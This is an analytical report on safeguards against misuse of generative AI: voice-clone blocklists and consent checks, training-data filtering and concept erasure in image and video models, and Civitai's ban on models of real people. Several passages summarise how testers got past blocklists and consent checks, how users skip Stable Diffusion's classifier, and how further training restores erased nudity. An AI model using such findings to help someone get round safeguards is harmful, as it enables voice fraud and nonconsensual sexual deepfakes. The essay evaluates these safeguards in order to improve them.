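When a customer uploads a sample, the software compares it with the list of blocked voices and rejects close matches. ElevenLabs has not published how its system makes the comparison. Speaker-recognition software generally converts each recording into a set of numbers describing the voice, measures the distance between the two sets, and treats the recordings as the same person if the distance is below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold lets through more altered or poor recordings of people on the list, while a higher one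 rejects more honest customers who sound like someone on it.

The second kind of error becomes more common as the list gets longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software wrongly matches an ordinary voice to any one listed name once in 10,000 comparisons, and that these errors are independent. It would then turn away about 5% of honest customers with 500 names on the list, and about 39% with 5,000. A blocklist can therefore protect a few hundred prominent people, but it could not protect everybody, even if a company had a recording of every voice.

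Two outside tests of the list disagree in part. Soon after the list was introduced, 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that its journalists had still managed to clone Biden's voice. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a larger test, *Attack of the Voice Clones*, on six of the most popular cloning tools, chosen by web traffic. For each tool, the researchers used about two minutes of public video of each of eight politicians and tried to make each voice deliver five false statements, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats, for 40 tests per tool and 240 in all.

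The tools produced a convincing fake in 193 tests (80%). ElevenLabs did best, producing convincing fakes in 14 of its 40 tests. It blocked all 25 attempts to use the voices of Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. All 14 fakes came from the 15 attempts with the European Union politicians Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, none of which it blocked.

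This comes close to a controlled experiment on a voice blocklist. The same tool, testers and five statements gave opposite results depending on which politicians the company had listed. The 25 blocked attempts amount to only five blocked voices, because the check applies when the user uploads a sample, not to each statement. Even so, the difference is too consistent to be chance. The list stopped the Center's researchers when they used the tool in the ordinary way, but 404 Media's reporters had earlier got around it deliberately. ElevenLabs may have improved the list before the Center's test.

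The same test shows how easily people could have switched services. Speechify and PlayHT produced convincing fakes in all 40 of their tests, including every one with the five voices that ElevenLabs blocked. Someone planning another Biden robocall in May 2024 could have used either of them. The value of d in the earlier formula could therefore have been very high, but nobody knows how many people tried a second service.

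Written rules made no visible difference. Speechify's terms prohibited deceptive cloning without the speaker's consent and PlayHT had no explicit policy on it, but both failed every test.

ElevenLabs has since lengthened the list. An earlier version of its help page described the blocked voices as those of political figures. The current version, *What are No-Go Voices?*, refers to prominent public figures. The company says the list covers hundreds of politicians, officials and celebrities, and that staff take action against users who keep trying to generate blocked voices. Nobody has published a repeat of the Center's test to see whether the list now includes Macron.

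### Proof that the speaker agreed

Most victims of voice fraud hear an imitation of an ordinary relative rather than a president. A scammer can take the relative's voice from a video on social media. The relevant safeguard for ordinary people is a consent check, and there are two main kinds.

With a tick-box check, the customer declares that they have the right to clone the voice, but the software does not verify this. A false declaration breaks the terms of service and perhaps the law, which may help the company or a prosecutor afterwards, but having to make one will not stop a fraudster.

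A recorded consent check requires the speaker to read out a particular sentence. In a properly built check, the software compares a transcript of the recording with the sentence it issued, compares the voice with the sample to be cloned, and makes sure the recording is live. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, recommends a sentence of about 20 words that names the model and is recorded directly from a microphone. It also notes that some systems can now imitate a speaker from a single sentence, so the consent recording itself is enough to make the clone.

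In a test published in March 2025, Consumer Reports used publicly available audio of one of its employees to try to clone the person's voice on six services. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar promise, and the researchers easily cloned the voice on all four. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

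Descript and Resemble AI had technical checks. NBC Miami described Descript as the only one of the six services with a somewhat effective safeguard, and reported that the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Consumer Reports considered Descript's check easy to bypass too. Counts of how many services failed therefore range from four to six, depending on whether weak checks are counted as safeguards.

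The main finding holds even though the test used a single voice, because one successful clone is enough to show that a service does not ask the speaker for consent. But the test cannot show how often cloning attempts succeed, or how often Descript's check would stop someone less persistent than a professional tester.

The Center's results from 2024 suggest caution about recorded statements. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed all required one, but the researchers got past the check in all 120 tests. The tools produced convincing fakes in 99 tests and poor copies in the other 21. An amateur might well have given up sooner than the researchers did.

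| Service | Convincing fakes of politicians, May 2024 | Check on an employee's voice, March 2025 | Consent check described by the company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 of 40 | Promise only | Live reading compared with the sample |
| Speechify | 40 of 40 | Promise only | Live reading compared with the sample, on its developer service |
| PlayHT | 40 of 40 | Promise only | Not known |
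| Descript | 34 of 40 | Recorded statement | Not known |
| Invideo AI | 38 of 40 | Not tested | Not known |
| Veed | 27 of 40 | Not tested | Not known |
| Lovo | Not tested | Promise only | Not known |
| Resemble AI | Not tested | Live recording | Not known |

ElevenLabs' documents describe its current check inconsistently. *Strengthening and protecting elections*, a statement for the 2026 elections, describes a "Voice CAPTCHA" that compares an uploaded voice with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. *Voice cloning*, a technical guide, describes a verification step in both the quick cloning product, which needs a minute or two of audio, and the better one, which needs at least half an hour. But the step-by-step instructions in *Instant Voice Cloning* mention only that the customer confirms having the right to clone the voice. If the instructions are complete, the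 product best suited to fraud still relies on the promise that Consumer Reports criticised. The technical guide also states that verification can establish that the customer was present and took part, but cannot guarantee whose recording it was.

Some larger companies have started with consent recordings. OpenAI, for example, requires developers who want to copy a voice to supply a consent recording along with the voice sample. It does not require one for new voices created from a written description, which do not copy a particular person.

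### The complaint against Speechify

The reading app Speechify also sells voice cloning through Speechify Studio. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general to investigate the company. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles had prepared the complaint, published as Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

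The students opened accounts and cloned two voices, a private person's and a public figure's. They typed in the texts of known scams, including a demand for an unpaid parcel fee, a boss asking for gift cards, a threat from the tax authority and a grandchild in custody who needed bail. Speechify generated audio for all of them. It also recreated the New Hampshire robocall in a voice cloned from one of Biden's speeches.

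Studio's apparent consent check showed customers a script to read aloud and then asked them to tick a box. According to the complaint, the software never verified the reading, and the Federation argues that presenting the script as a safeguard therefore deceives customers. Cloning required a paid plan, advertised at $19 a month, but the complaint alleges that this barrier also had gaps.

These are allegations by a group that wants Speechify punished, and no regulator has ruled on them, but they agree with the two earlier tests. In May 2024, March 2025 and the first half of 2026, three organisations each found that Speechify would clone a voice without confirming that the speaker had consented. According to the complaint, Speechify also did not answer Consumer Reports' questions in 2025, which the Federation treats as evidence that the company knew of the problem and did nothing about it.

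Speechify does not appear to have replied to the complaint publicly, but it did change the developer service that other companies use to build cloning into their own products. Previously, a developer only had to send a name and an email address as proof of consent. Under the new method, described in Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker reads a single-use phrase from Speechify that soon expires. Speechify checks that the words match the phrase and the voice matches the sample, and keeps the recording. It switched off the old method for every customer on 23 September 2026, eight weeks after the complaint. It gave developers much less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability.

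On paper this is the strongest consent check that any of the tested companies has described, but it does not apply to existing clones, so a voice that somebody cloned under an invented name in August still works. The announcement and Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* also describe the check only for the developer service, whereas the students tested Studio. The complaint preceded the change and may have prompted it. No outsider has published a test of the new check.

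### What the fraud figures record

No published before-and-after study shows that a consent check, a blocklist or a payment requirement reduced voice fraud. ElevenLabs' public statements describe its safeguards in some detail but don't include the number of fraudulent clips, refused clones or banned accounts. Official loss figures cannot show whether the safeguards worked either.

Americans reported losing nearly $3 billion to impostor scams in 2023, according to Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025). The FTC's figure for 2025 was $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure, as the Consumer Federation of America (2026) noted when it announced its complaint. According to FBI figures cited in the complaint, losses to people posing as government officials doubled from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025.

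The totals do not separate cloned voices from other methods, such as text messages, emails and calls in which impostors use their own voices. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic. Brookman quotes people who were sure they had heard a grandson or a daughter. Some of them probably heard a clone, but frightened people also mistook impostors for relatives before the technology existed. Even a victim who correctly suspects a clone cannot know which company's software made it.

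Even a perfect consent check would not stop scams that don't imitate a particular person. Of the scams in the Speechify complaint, those impersonating a boss or a grandchild need a specific voice, but those impersonating a parcel company or the tax authority can use any stock voice that comes with a speech tool. The FBI's category of government impersonation consists largely of calls and messages of this second kind. A filter on the text could catch them. ElevenLabs reports that its automated systems look for scams and can block some content before the software generates it, but it has not published how many scams they catch. Such a filter also works best on a typed script, and Brookman warns that newer software can convert a caller's speech into another person's voice during the conversation.

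Even a good safeguard would be invisible in totals this large. Suppose that cloned voices accounted for 5% of the $3.5 billion, or $175 million, and that one company's tool made 40% of those clones. Suppose its new check stopped half of that fraud, and half of what it stopped moved elsewhere. These numbers are invented. The net reduction would be

$3.5 billion × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = $17.5 million

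or 0.5% of the total. Between 2023 and 2025 the total rose by about $250 million a year on average. A statistician looking only at the FTC's series would have no chance of finding the effect, and the rise in losses is equally poor evidence that the safeguards failed.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites a 697% rise in incidents involving "voice" in the year to March 2024. The figure comes from a keyword search of an AI incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That year began just after ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers, but the rise does not show that the restriction failed. Better reporting of voice scams would raise the figure just as more scams would.

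Better data would have to come from sources other than national totals. Banks and police forces could keep any recordings of suspected voice-clone calls, and the cloning companies could run their detectors on them and publish the results each month. After a year or two, researchers could carry out the interrupted time series analysis described earlier for at least one company's share of these calls.

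### Professionals and amateurs

Criminals do not need a commercial service to clone a voice. Brookman mentions a British energy executive who sent $240,000 to Hungary in 2019 because he believed he was talking to his boss, more than three years before ElevenLabs' first scandal. Downloadable voice models have spread since. Microsoft released one called VibeVoice in 2025, then withdrew it. People who run these models can leave out any consent check. If a single sentence is now enough for some cloning systems, a short clip from social media will do. Quality matters less on the telephone, which removes much of the detail in a voice.

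According to Claburn in The Register, Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that open-source cloning software complicates matters but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. Her case is weaker for the overseas gangs that Brookman describes, who make a living from fraud and already convert voices live during calls. A consent check at ElevenLabs or Speechify delays them by an afternoon, so for them d is probably close to 1.

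Consent checks might stop some amateurs. Brookman also describes a high-school athletic director in Maryland who, according to police, used AI to fake a recording of his principal making racist and antisemitic remarks after the two had discussed the director's poor work. A blocklist would not have helped, because no company lists school principals. Requiring the principal to read out a new sentence might have, because a man with a grudge against one colleague may not look for software to install at home to avoid the check. Cases like this seriously harm the victim but may never appear in the FTC's loss figures, since nobody loses money.

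## Safety filters on image models that anyone can download

When Speechify switched off its old consent method, the change reached every developer on the same day. Stability AI could not update Stable Diffusion for everyone at once, because people had already copied the image model to their own computers. The company tried two kinds of filter within four months of the model's release in August 2022. Users could leave out the first, and most ignored the version of the model that contained the second.

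### Two filters in four months

Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a "Safety Classifier" that was included with the software by default and removed pictures "that may not be desired by the model user". It says users could readily adjust the classifier's settings. By this description, the classifier protected users from pictures they didn't want to see, while the people shown in the pictures were protected only by the licence, which made users responsible for legal and ethical use.

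The classifier was a separate program that inspected each picture the model made from a text request and withheld it if it looked sexual. The model file was the same with or without the classifier, so software that skipped this check showed every picture. The model's description page could only state that use with the filter was the "intended use", as Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* shows. In its current policy, *Stable Safety*, Stability AI promises to filter requests and pictures in hosted services, and to filter the training images for models it develops alone.

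Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, was the first version to rely on filtered training images. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained it on part of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images from the web, after using an automatic filter to remove adult content. A model trained on few sexual images is bad at making them, and there is no separate filter program for users to remove.

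The reaction was hostile. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce sexual images and images of celebrities, and called the choices controversial. A moderator of an online group for AI-made sexual images complained to The Decoder that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that users could train sexual content back into the model, conceding that the filter was not permanent. He also said that no critic had explained why the company should publish a model that had learned from both sexual content and images of children. This is a strong reason to filter, since a model that has learned from both may be able to combine them.

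On 7 December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, saying in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had adjusted its filters in response to users. According to the company, the first filter had mistaken so many ordinary photographs for adult content that the training data contained far fewer people, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of anyone. The new filter removed adult content less aggressively, and the company trained version 2.0 further on the larger collection. If that account is right, the loosening mostly brought back harmless photographs.

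### Why the cleaner version changed little

Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, along with the add-ons made for it and the habits they had formed. The licence for version 1 also let people redistribute it, so new users could get it too.

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models that users had adapted from each generation and counted those tagged as sexual content. They also reported the ratio of sexual to ordinary models, which lets readers calculate the number of ordinary ones.

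| Generation | Training images | Sexual models | Ordinary models (approx.) | Sexual models per 100 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2022 | Web images, little filtering | 37,075 | 76,000 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x, 2022 | Adult content filtered out | 186 | 930 | 20 |
| SDXL, 2023 | Filtering not described | 19,015 | 28,000 | 69 |

Searches for sexual images on the site showed the same pattern, returning 128 results for version 2, compared with at least 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL, the larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues consider this strong evidence that filtering the training data reduces sexual use, though they acknowledge that users' preferences and other changes to the model may have contributed.

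Version 1 has about 200 times as many sexual models as version 2, but it also has about 80 times as many ordinary ones. Relative to ordinary use, sexual use of version 2 was lower by a factor of about two and a half. The rest of the gap exists because few people adapted version 2 for anything, partly since the filter also spoiled pictures of clothed people. Version 2 also came with a new component for interpreting text, and many requests that had worked with version 1 stopped working, though version 2.1 restored some of them.

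The counts also cover every kind of sexual model, including those for drawings and invented people. Kamachee and colleagues assume that sexual use in general is a fair guide to nonconsensual use, which is plausible but untested.

The effect on the tool itself was very large, but the net effect across all tools was probably close to zero, because people who wanted sexual deepfakes already had version 1 and did not need to move to a rival. Nobody counted such images across all tools before and after November 2022. The closest figure is an estimate by the moderation company ActiveFence, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, that online threads about making sexual images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023.

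They also infer from SDXL's popularity for sexual content that Stability AI resumed training on such content after the protests. That is possible, but the company's technical paper on SDXL doesn't indicate whether it did.

### Editing a finished model

Retraining a large image model from scratch is expensive. Concept erasure is a cheaper alternative in which a developer edits a finished model so that it no longer produces certain content, such as nudity or a particular painter's style. The edit changes the model's weights, so users cannot remove it by leaving out a separate filter program.

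Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step it predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the user's request changes the prediction. Many erasure methods use this to set a target for the edited model:

target = ε₀(z, ∅) − λ × [ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy image, ε₀ is the original model's prediction, c is the unwanted subject and ∅ is an empty request. The part in brackets is how the prediction changes when the request names the subject. Image software normally adds a multiple of that change to steer the picture towards the request. The erasure target instead subtracts λ times the change. The developer then adjusts the model until its prediction for c matches the target, so that a request for the subject steers the picture away from it.

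Erasing a subject from an image model is difficult because the model does not store each subject separately. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), a model could still draw a red car after "car" was erased, and erasing "red car" made it worse at drawing red buses. Nudity is even harder to erase because the model uses much of the same knowledge to draw clothed people.

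*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 variants of these and similar methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It took 200 requests that reliably led the original model to produce nudity and counted how many no longer did so in each edited model. It then rewrote the requests to remove the nudity and scored how well the pictures matched the new wording. Separate tests covered harmless scenes with several objects, such as a green banana and a brown dog. The last column below gives a standard measure of how much a model's pictures differ from real photographs, where lower is better.

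| Method | Nudity requests suppressed | Match to harmless versions | Scenes with several objects | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | baseline | baseline | 17.9 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −93% | −84% | 73.1 |
| ResAlign (milder setting) | 100% | −11% | −3% | 18.5 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −15% | 0% | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −2% | +1% | 18.2 |
| SPM | 59% | −3% | 0% | 18.0 |
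| FMN | 32% | −7% | −4% | 17.7 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure consistently damages a model's ability to compose scenes, but the damage varies by method. EraseDiff suppressed every request because it more or less stopped the model from drawing. ACE suppressed 199 of the 200 requests with no overall loss in scene composition, although its score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell by 31%. A developer who chose the right method could remove most nudity from Stable Diffusion with a modest loss of quality.

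The edit also has to last when users train the model further, as people often do with a few pictures so that it can draw, say, their own pet. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used four unrelated photographs of a dog to further train models from which six earlier methods had erased nudity. Before this training, the models produced nudity for between 2% and 52% of the test requests, depending on the method. Afterwards the range was 14% to 83%. The method that had looked best rose from 2% to 30%. ResAlign, which was designed with further training in mind, rose only from 12% to 14%, and a new method that Li and colleagues propose rose from 2% to 6%. They add that no existing method of this kind, including theirs, is guaranteed to stop someone from deliberately training the erased subject back in.

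These percentages depend heavily on how the testers detect nudity. Li and colleagues counted a failure whenever their detector, NudeNet, found any of nine kinds of exposed skin, including feet, armpits and bellies, so an image of a clothed woman in sandals could count as a failure. In *TEA* (2026), a study of another erasure method, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of images from an unedited model, FLUX.1-dev. A second detector, which judges the picture as a whole, rated only 11.5% of the same images as sexual. Results for the same methods also differ between the two evaluations of erasure. UCE suppressed 93.5% of the requests in one and 72% in the other, which used different requests and a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion. The rise after training on the dog is more reliable than any single percentage, because the team used the same requests and detector before and after.

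Developers use this kind of editing. In its report for the year to April 2025, Stability AI says it trains unsafe concepts out of its models before release, partly with LoRAs made for the purpose, and that a British police unit helped test Stable Diffusion 3. The tests it describes took place before release, and the erasure research suggests that a model that passes them can change once users train it further.

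### The models behind one request board

Stability AI's moderators can see only what passes through the company's own services. In the same year, the company sent 13 reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports. To find out what people make with downloaded copies of its models, researchers have to look in the places where the images end up.

Cui and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, counted AI-made sexual images and videos on a 4chan board where users post photographs and ask others to make sexual versions. They collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 49,874 image and video files. One detector removed images that were not sexual. Hive AI, a commercial detector, then classified 13,539 of the remaining images as fully synthetic. A third detector, which the team had trained on 206 pictures, identified 2,363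 real photographs in which only part of the picture, such as the clothing, had been changed. The team checked 200 of the 8,203 videos, judged more than 98% of them to be AI-made sexual content, and counted all 8,203. The total was 24,105 images and videos.

Hive AI also gives a ranked list of the models that may have made a file. For each fully synthetic image, the team used the top-ranked model. For each video, it ran the detector on five frames and used the most common result. On this basis, the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, made 42.4% of the fully synthetic images (42.7% in the paper's abstract), and Flux made 15.3%. Wan, a downloadable video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made 66.5% of the videos, and the next most common, Hunyuan, made 7.3%.

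The findings above all depend on Hive AI. Cui and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found it the best automatic tool for telling AI images from real ones, but identifying which model made an image is harder. They report no test of how often it identifies the right model. A detector may also attribute images from an unfamiliar model to a familiar one, which would inflate the share attributed to popular models such as Stable Diffusion. The team excluded the 2,363 altered photographs from the attribution because detectors often classify such images as real.

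Another of the team's findings partly avoids the problem. Users of the board had shared links to 4,216 adapted models, and the team could identify their base models without a detector. SDXL was the base for 35.9% and Flux for 29.5%. These proportions differ from Hive AI's, but the same model families are the most common.

The study also covers only one board over 41 days, and the team could not see private groups or the output of commercial nudification sites. The team treated every AI-made sexual image as a picture of a real person, so the count of 24,105 may include some invented people. The figures are good evidence of which models this public community relied on, but weak evidence of those models' share of all abuse.

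### A filtered model that abusers adopted

Alibaba says in one sentence of Wan's technical report that it scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Kamachee and colleagues asked for details and received no reply. They examined ten families of downloadable video models and found that Wan was the only one whose published documents mentioned such filtering, and that no developer reported using concept erasure or a similar edit.

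Stable Diffusion 2 and Alibaba's Wan were both trained on filtered data, but abusers avoided Stable Diffusion 2 and adopted Wan. Kamachee and colleagues lean towards the explanation that Wan's filter was weaker. Their Civitai figures could also mean that nearly everybody used Wan, since it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they found from the models they compared and 91% of the ordinary ones. On Reddit, however, Wan made up 40% of the search results in sexual forums and 16% in ordinary ones, which suggests that it had a particular appeal for sexual content.

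A third difference, which may matter more than the other two, is that Stable Diffusion 2 competed with a free, unfiltered predecessor only three months older, while Wan had no unfiltered rival of similar quality. People who wanted sexual videos therefore had a good reason to train Wan to make them. If this explanation is right, the same filter could look like a success or a failure depending on what else was available to download.

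### Yearly counts of child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them taken down, reported in January 2026 that the number of photorealistic AI videos of such abuse it had found rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025, as Kamachee and colleagues note. That is about 265 times as many, so the 2024 number must have been very small. Reports involving generative AI to the American clearing house rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but those also cover things like guides to grooming children and nudification apps.

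Both organisations count what people find and report, so the totals rise with more searching as well as with more abuse. Neither total identifies the model that made the material. The number of videos rose in the year Wan appeared, but video generators on companies' own servers also improved that year. The totals cannot show whether a filter prevented anything, because nobody knows how many videos there would have been if Alibaba had filtered less, or more carefully. They also cover only children, while most of the evidence on filters concerns adults.

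### Is it still worth filtering?

Kamachee and colleagues apply their argument about friction to filtering before release, which they do not claim is decisive. Someone who wants sexual images from a model that has never learned to make them must first collect pictures, find computing power and train the model further. They cite an experimental erasure method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, more than ten times the length of the dog training. They argue that early releases matter most, because the first widely used model attracts the tools, guides and users that later ones inherit.

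The CISPA study gives some support to the idea that lack of skill still limits abuse. The board received 16,876 requests in 41 days, and the team could match only 22.6% of them to a response. The team's face-matching software must have missed some responses, but many people evidently asked for images that they could not make themselves and did not get. Cost also seems to limit the makers. Video made up only a third of the material, and Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to hardware, since Wan needs three times as much graphics memory as SDXL.

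However, once one person has trained a model, everyone who downloads it can use it without repeating that work. Users of the board shared 4,216 adapted models, and the publishers described 1,451 of them as sexual. Skilled users also help unskilled ones. 61 accounts posted 4,981 of the items, about a fifth of the total, and 17 of the 61 gave others practical advice. A filter that stops nine people in ten from making images themselves does much less to reduce misuse if the tenth makes images for others on request.

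Filtering before release therefore seems worth doing, though its effect is smaller than the Stable Diffusion 2 figures suggest. It will probably do most when the filtered model is clearly better than the unfiltered ones already in circulation, because users then have to give up quality to avoid the filter. It does little when the older model is nearly as good, as in November 2022. Filtering also loses the developer users and makes the model's pictures of people worse, while the benefit goes to strangers. A law such as the one Arkansas passed in April 2025, which lets the state sue developers of image tools that lacked reasonable safeguards, could give developers more reason to filter.

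How long safeguards make misuse harder depends on how easily people can find adapted models that others have already trained. The makers of the original models have little control over this, but the sites that host the adapted models can influence it.

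## Civitai's ban on models of real people, 2025

In May 2025 Civitai, the main public site for sharing adapted image models, banned all models and pictures of real people, and it then deleted at least 50,000 models. By then people had been downloading such models for two and a half years, and volunteers were already copying them elsewhere. Several studies have since counted the copies, but there is much less evidence on whether people made fewer sexual deepfakes because of the ban.

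### The catalogue before the ban

The best baseline comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, four in five of them LoRAs, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December, the last month of the count.

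Of the roughly 2,000 models of real people that the team labelled by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Not all of the subjects were famous: more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models also carried an Instagram tag, and one person with that tag had fewer than 10,000 followers. Half of the accounts supplying the models, 1,397, had published only one, while one account had published 975. Tips to all the accounts came to about $1,500, or four cents a model, so hardly anyone can have been publishing models for Civitai's payments.

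Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw". The tags probably understate how many people wanted the models for sexual images, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. The site prohibited showing real people in a suggestive context but allowed models of them, so someone could publish a LoRA of an actress as long as the sample pictures were decent, regardless of what people later made with it.

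Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of children much better. Hawkins and his co-authors found no models that broke this rule, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material. A host that checks uploads can apparently keep a category of model out of its public catalogue, although people who make that material also have strong reasons not to publish it openly.

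### How Civitai reached a full ban

Civitai had previously restricted sexual images of real people only in parts of the site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that, on the day the outlet published an investigation of Civitai, the company began blocking requests to its own image generator that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The filter did not affect models that people ran at home.

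In August 2024 Civitai prohibited requests for depictions of real people in its marketplace, where users offer virtual currency to anyone who makes the model or picture they want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 sought depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Such requests continued after the prohibition, but the 323 cover the whole period, so the total doesn't show whether the rule made them less common.

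The same study found a small example of uneven enforcement. Civitai attached a notice to some requests for real people, reminding users that only work-safe pictures were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the 299 requests that were not openly sexual but on only 58% of the 24 that were.

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Models of real people could stay, but the site stopped letting uploaders earn money from them and made them harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Uploaders had been earning little, so the loss of income probably mattered less than the loss of visibility.

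Civitai announced the full ban on 22 May in a post called *Policy Update* (2025). It covered any depiction of a real person, famous or not, however innocent the picture. Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files before Civitai deleted them. The company described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change that week.

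Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). The main American law, the Take It Down Act, passed in the same month. It makes publishing sexual deepfakes a crime and, from May 2026, requires platforms to give victims a way to have them removed (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, *It Takes a Forum*, 2026). The Act covers images and does not require sites to delete LoRAs. Payment companies had more immediate leverage over Civitai because it needed them to charge its customers, and the one-week deadline fits their demands better than the law's timetable.

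A complete ban is easier to apply than the old rule, because moderators no longer have to decide whether a picture is suggestive. They still have to notice that a model depicts a real person, and 404 Media pointed out that automated systems would not recognise people who are not well known.

### The copies on Hugging Face

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, surveyed 221,304 models on Civitai before the ban and found that 33,804 of them (15%) carried a flag for real people. The figure of at least 50,000 deleted models also comes from their data. The totals are compatible because the catalogue was growing and some uploaders presumably left out the "Celebrity" tag. At December's rate, the count by Hawkins and colleagues would have risen from 34,439 to about 46,000 in five more months.

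Civitai users began organising on the chat service Discord to save models in early May, after the company said that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. The group grew to hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for copying models in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models and found that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

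That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. It is a minimum, since the reporter searched only one host and the volunteers were still adding files. But one volunteer told 404 Media that they could not back up "many thousands" of models.

Saving a tenth of the models could preserve much more than a tenth of their use. On Civitai, the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for 9.6% of all downloads. If the volunteers saved popular models first, as seems likely, most people looking for a model of a well-known actress could still have found one. The ban also could not remove copies that users had already downloaded, as Wagner and Cetinic point out.

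Copies did become harder to find. The files on Hugging Face had names that did not identify the person, so users had to know about a separate index that the volunteers had built. A regular on a deepfake forum would know about it, but a teenager who had just thought of making a deepfake probably would not.

404 Media asked Hugging Face several times for comment and about its plans to moderate the models, but received no answer. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause in the site's policy prohibiting content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all of these models. But 404 Media found only a rule against sexual content made without consent, and nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people. The policy may have changed between the two readings.

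Hugging Face had been a minor host of such models until then. Hawkins and his co-authors found fewer than 200 there in December 2024 for the more popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Their search was narrower than 404 Media's, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 200 and 5,000.

More recent evidence suggests that Hugging Face did not clear out the volunteers' files. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed the links from one archive of deleted models, also unnamed here, and found 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, in 942 collections belonging to 424 accounts. These were harmful models of every kind, and only some depict real people. Four fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one, which helps explain why Hugging Face, which relies heavily on reports from users, missed them. A quarter of the archive's entries had a copy on Hugging Face,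 so the company could remove a good part of the archive's supply by acting against a few hundred accounts.

### New models on eight sites

Wang and his co-authors made the broadest attempt to find out where harmful models went. They searched eight model-sharing sites, including Civitai, Hugging Face and the archive, using 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules. They then used an AI model to identify models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one site prohibited or restricted. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models.

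Three quarters of them advertised sexual content, and 38% infringed intellectual property, typically by copying a cartoon or game character. Only 935 (3.9%) offered a real person's likeness.

That figure of 935 is far below the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai alone, but the ban may not explain the whole difference, because the two searches worked differently. Hawkins and colleagues used a tag that uploaders applied themselves, while keywords such as "deepfake" would miss a model whose page gave only an actress's name. Wang and colleagues also report that their classifier tended to overlook real people, especially under nicknames or altered spellings. The 935 is therefore consistent with either a successful clean-up of Civitai or a less successful one.

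In the study, April 2025 had the largest spike in new harmful models of any month. The archive held 62% of that month's models, and 79% of those arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first set of new rules. Civitai itself gained 451 harmful models in April, which implies that at least about 580 reached the archive on the 24th. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish.

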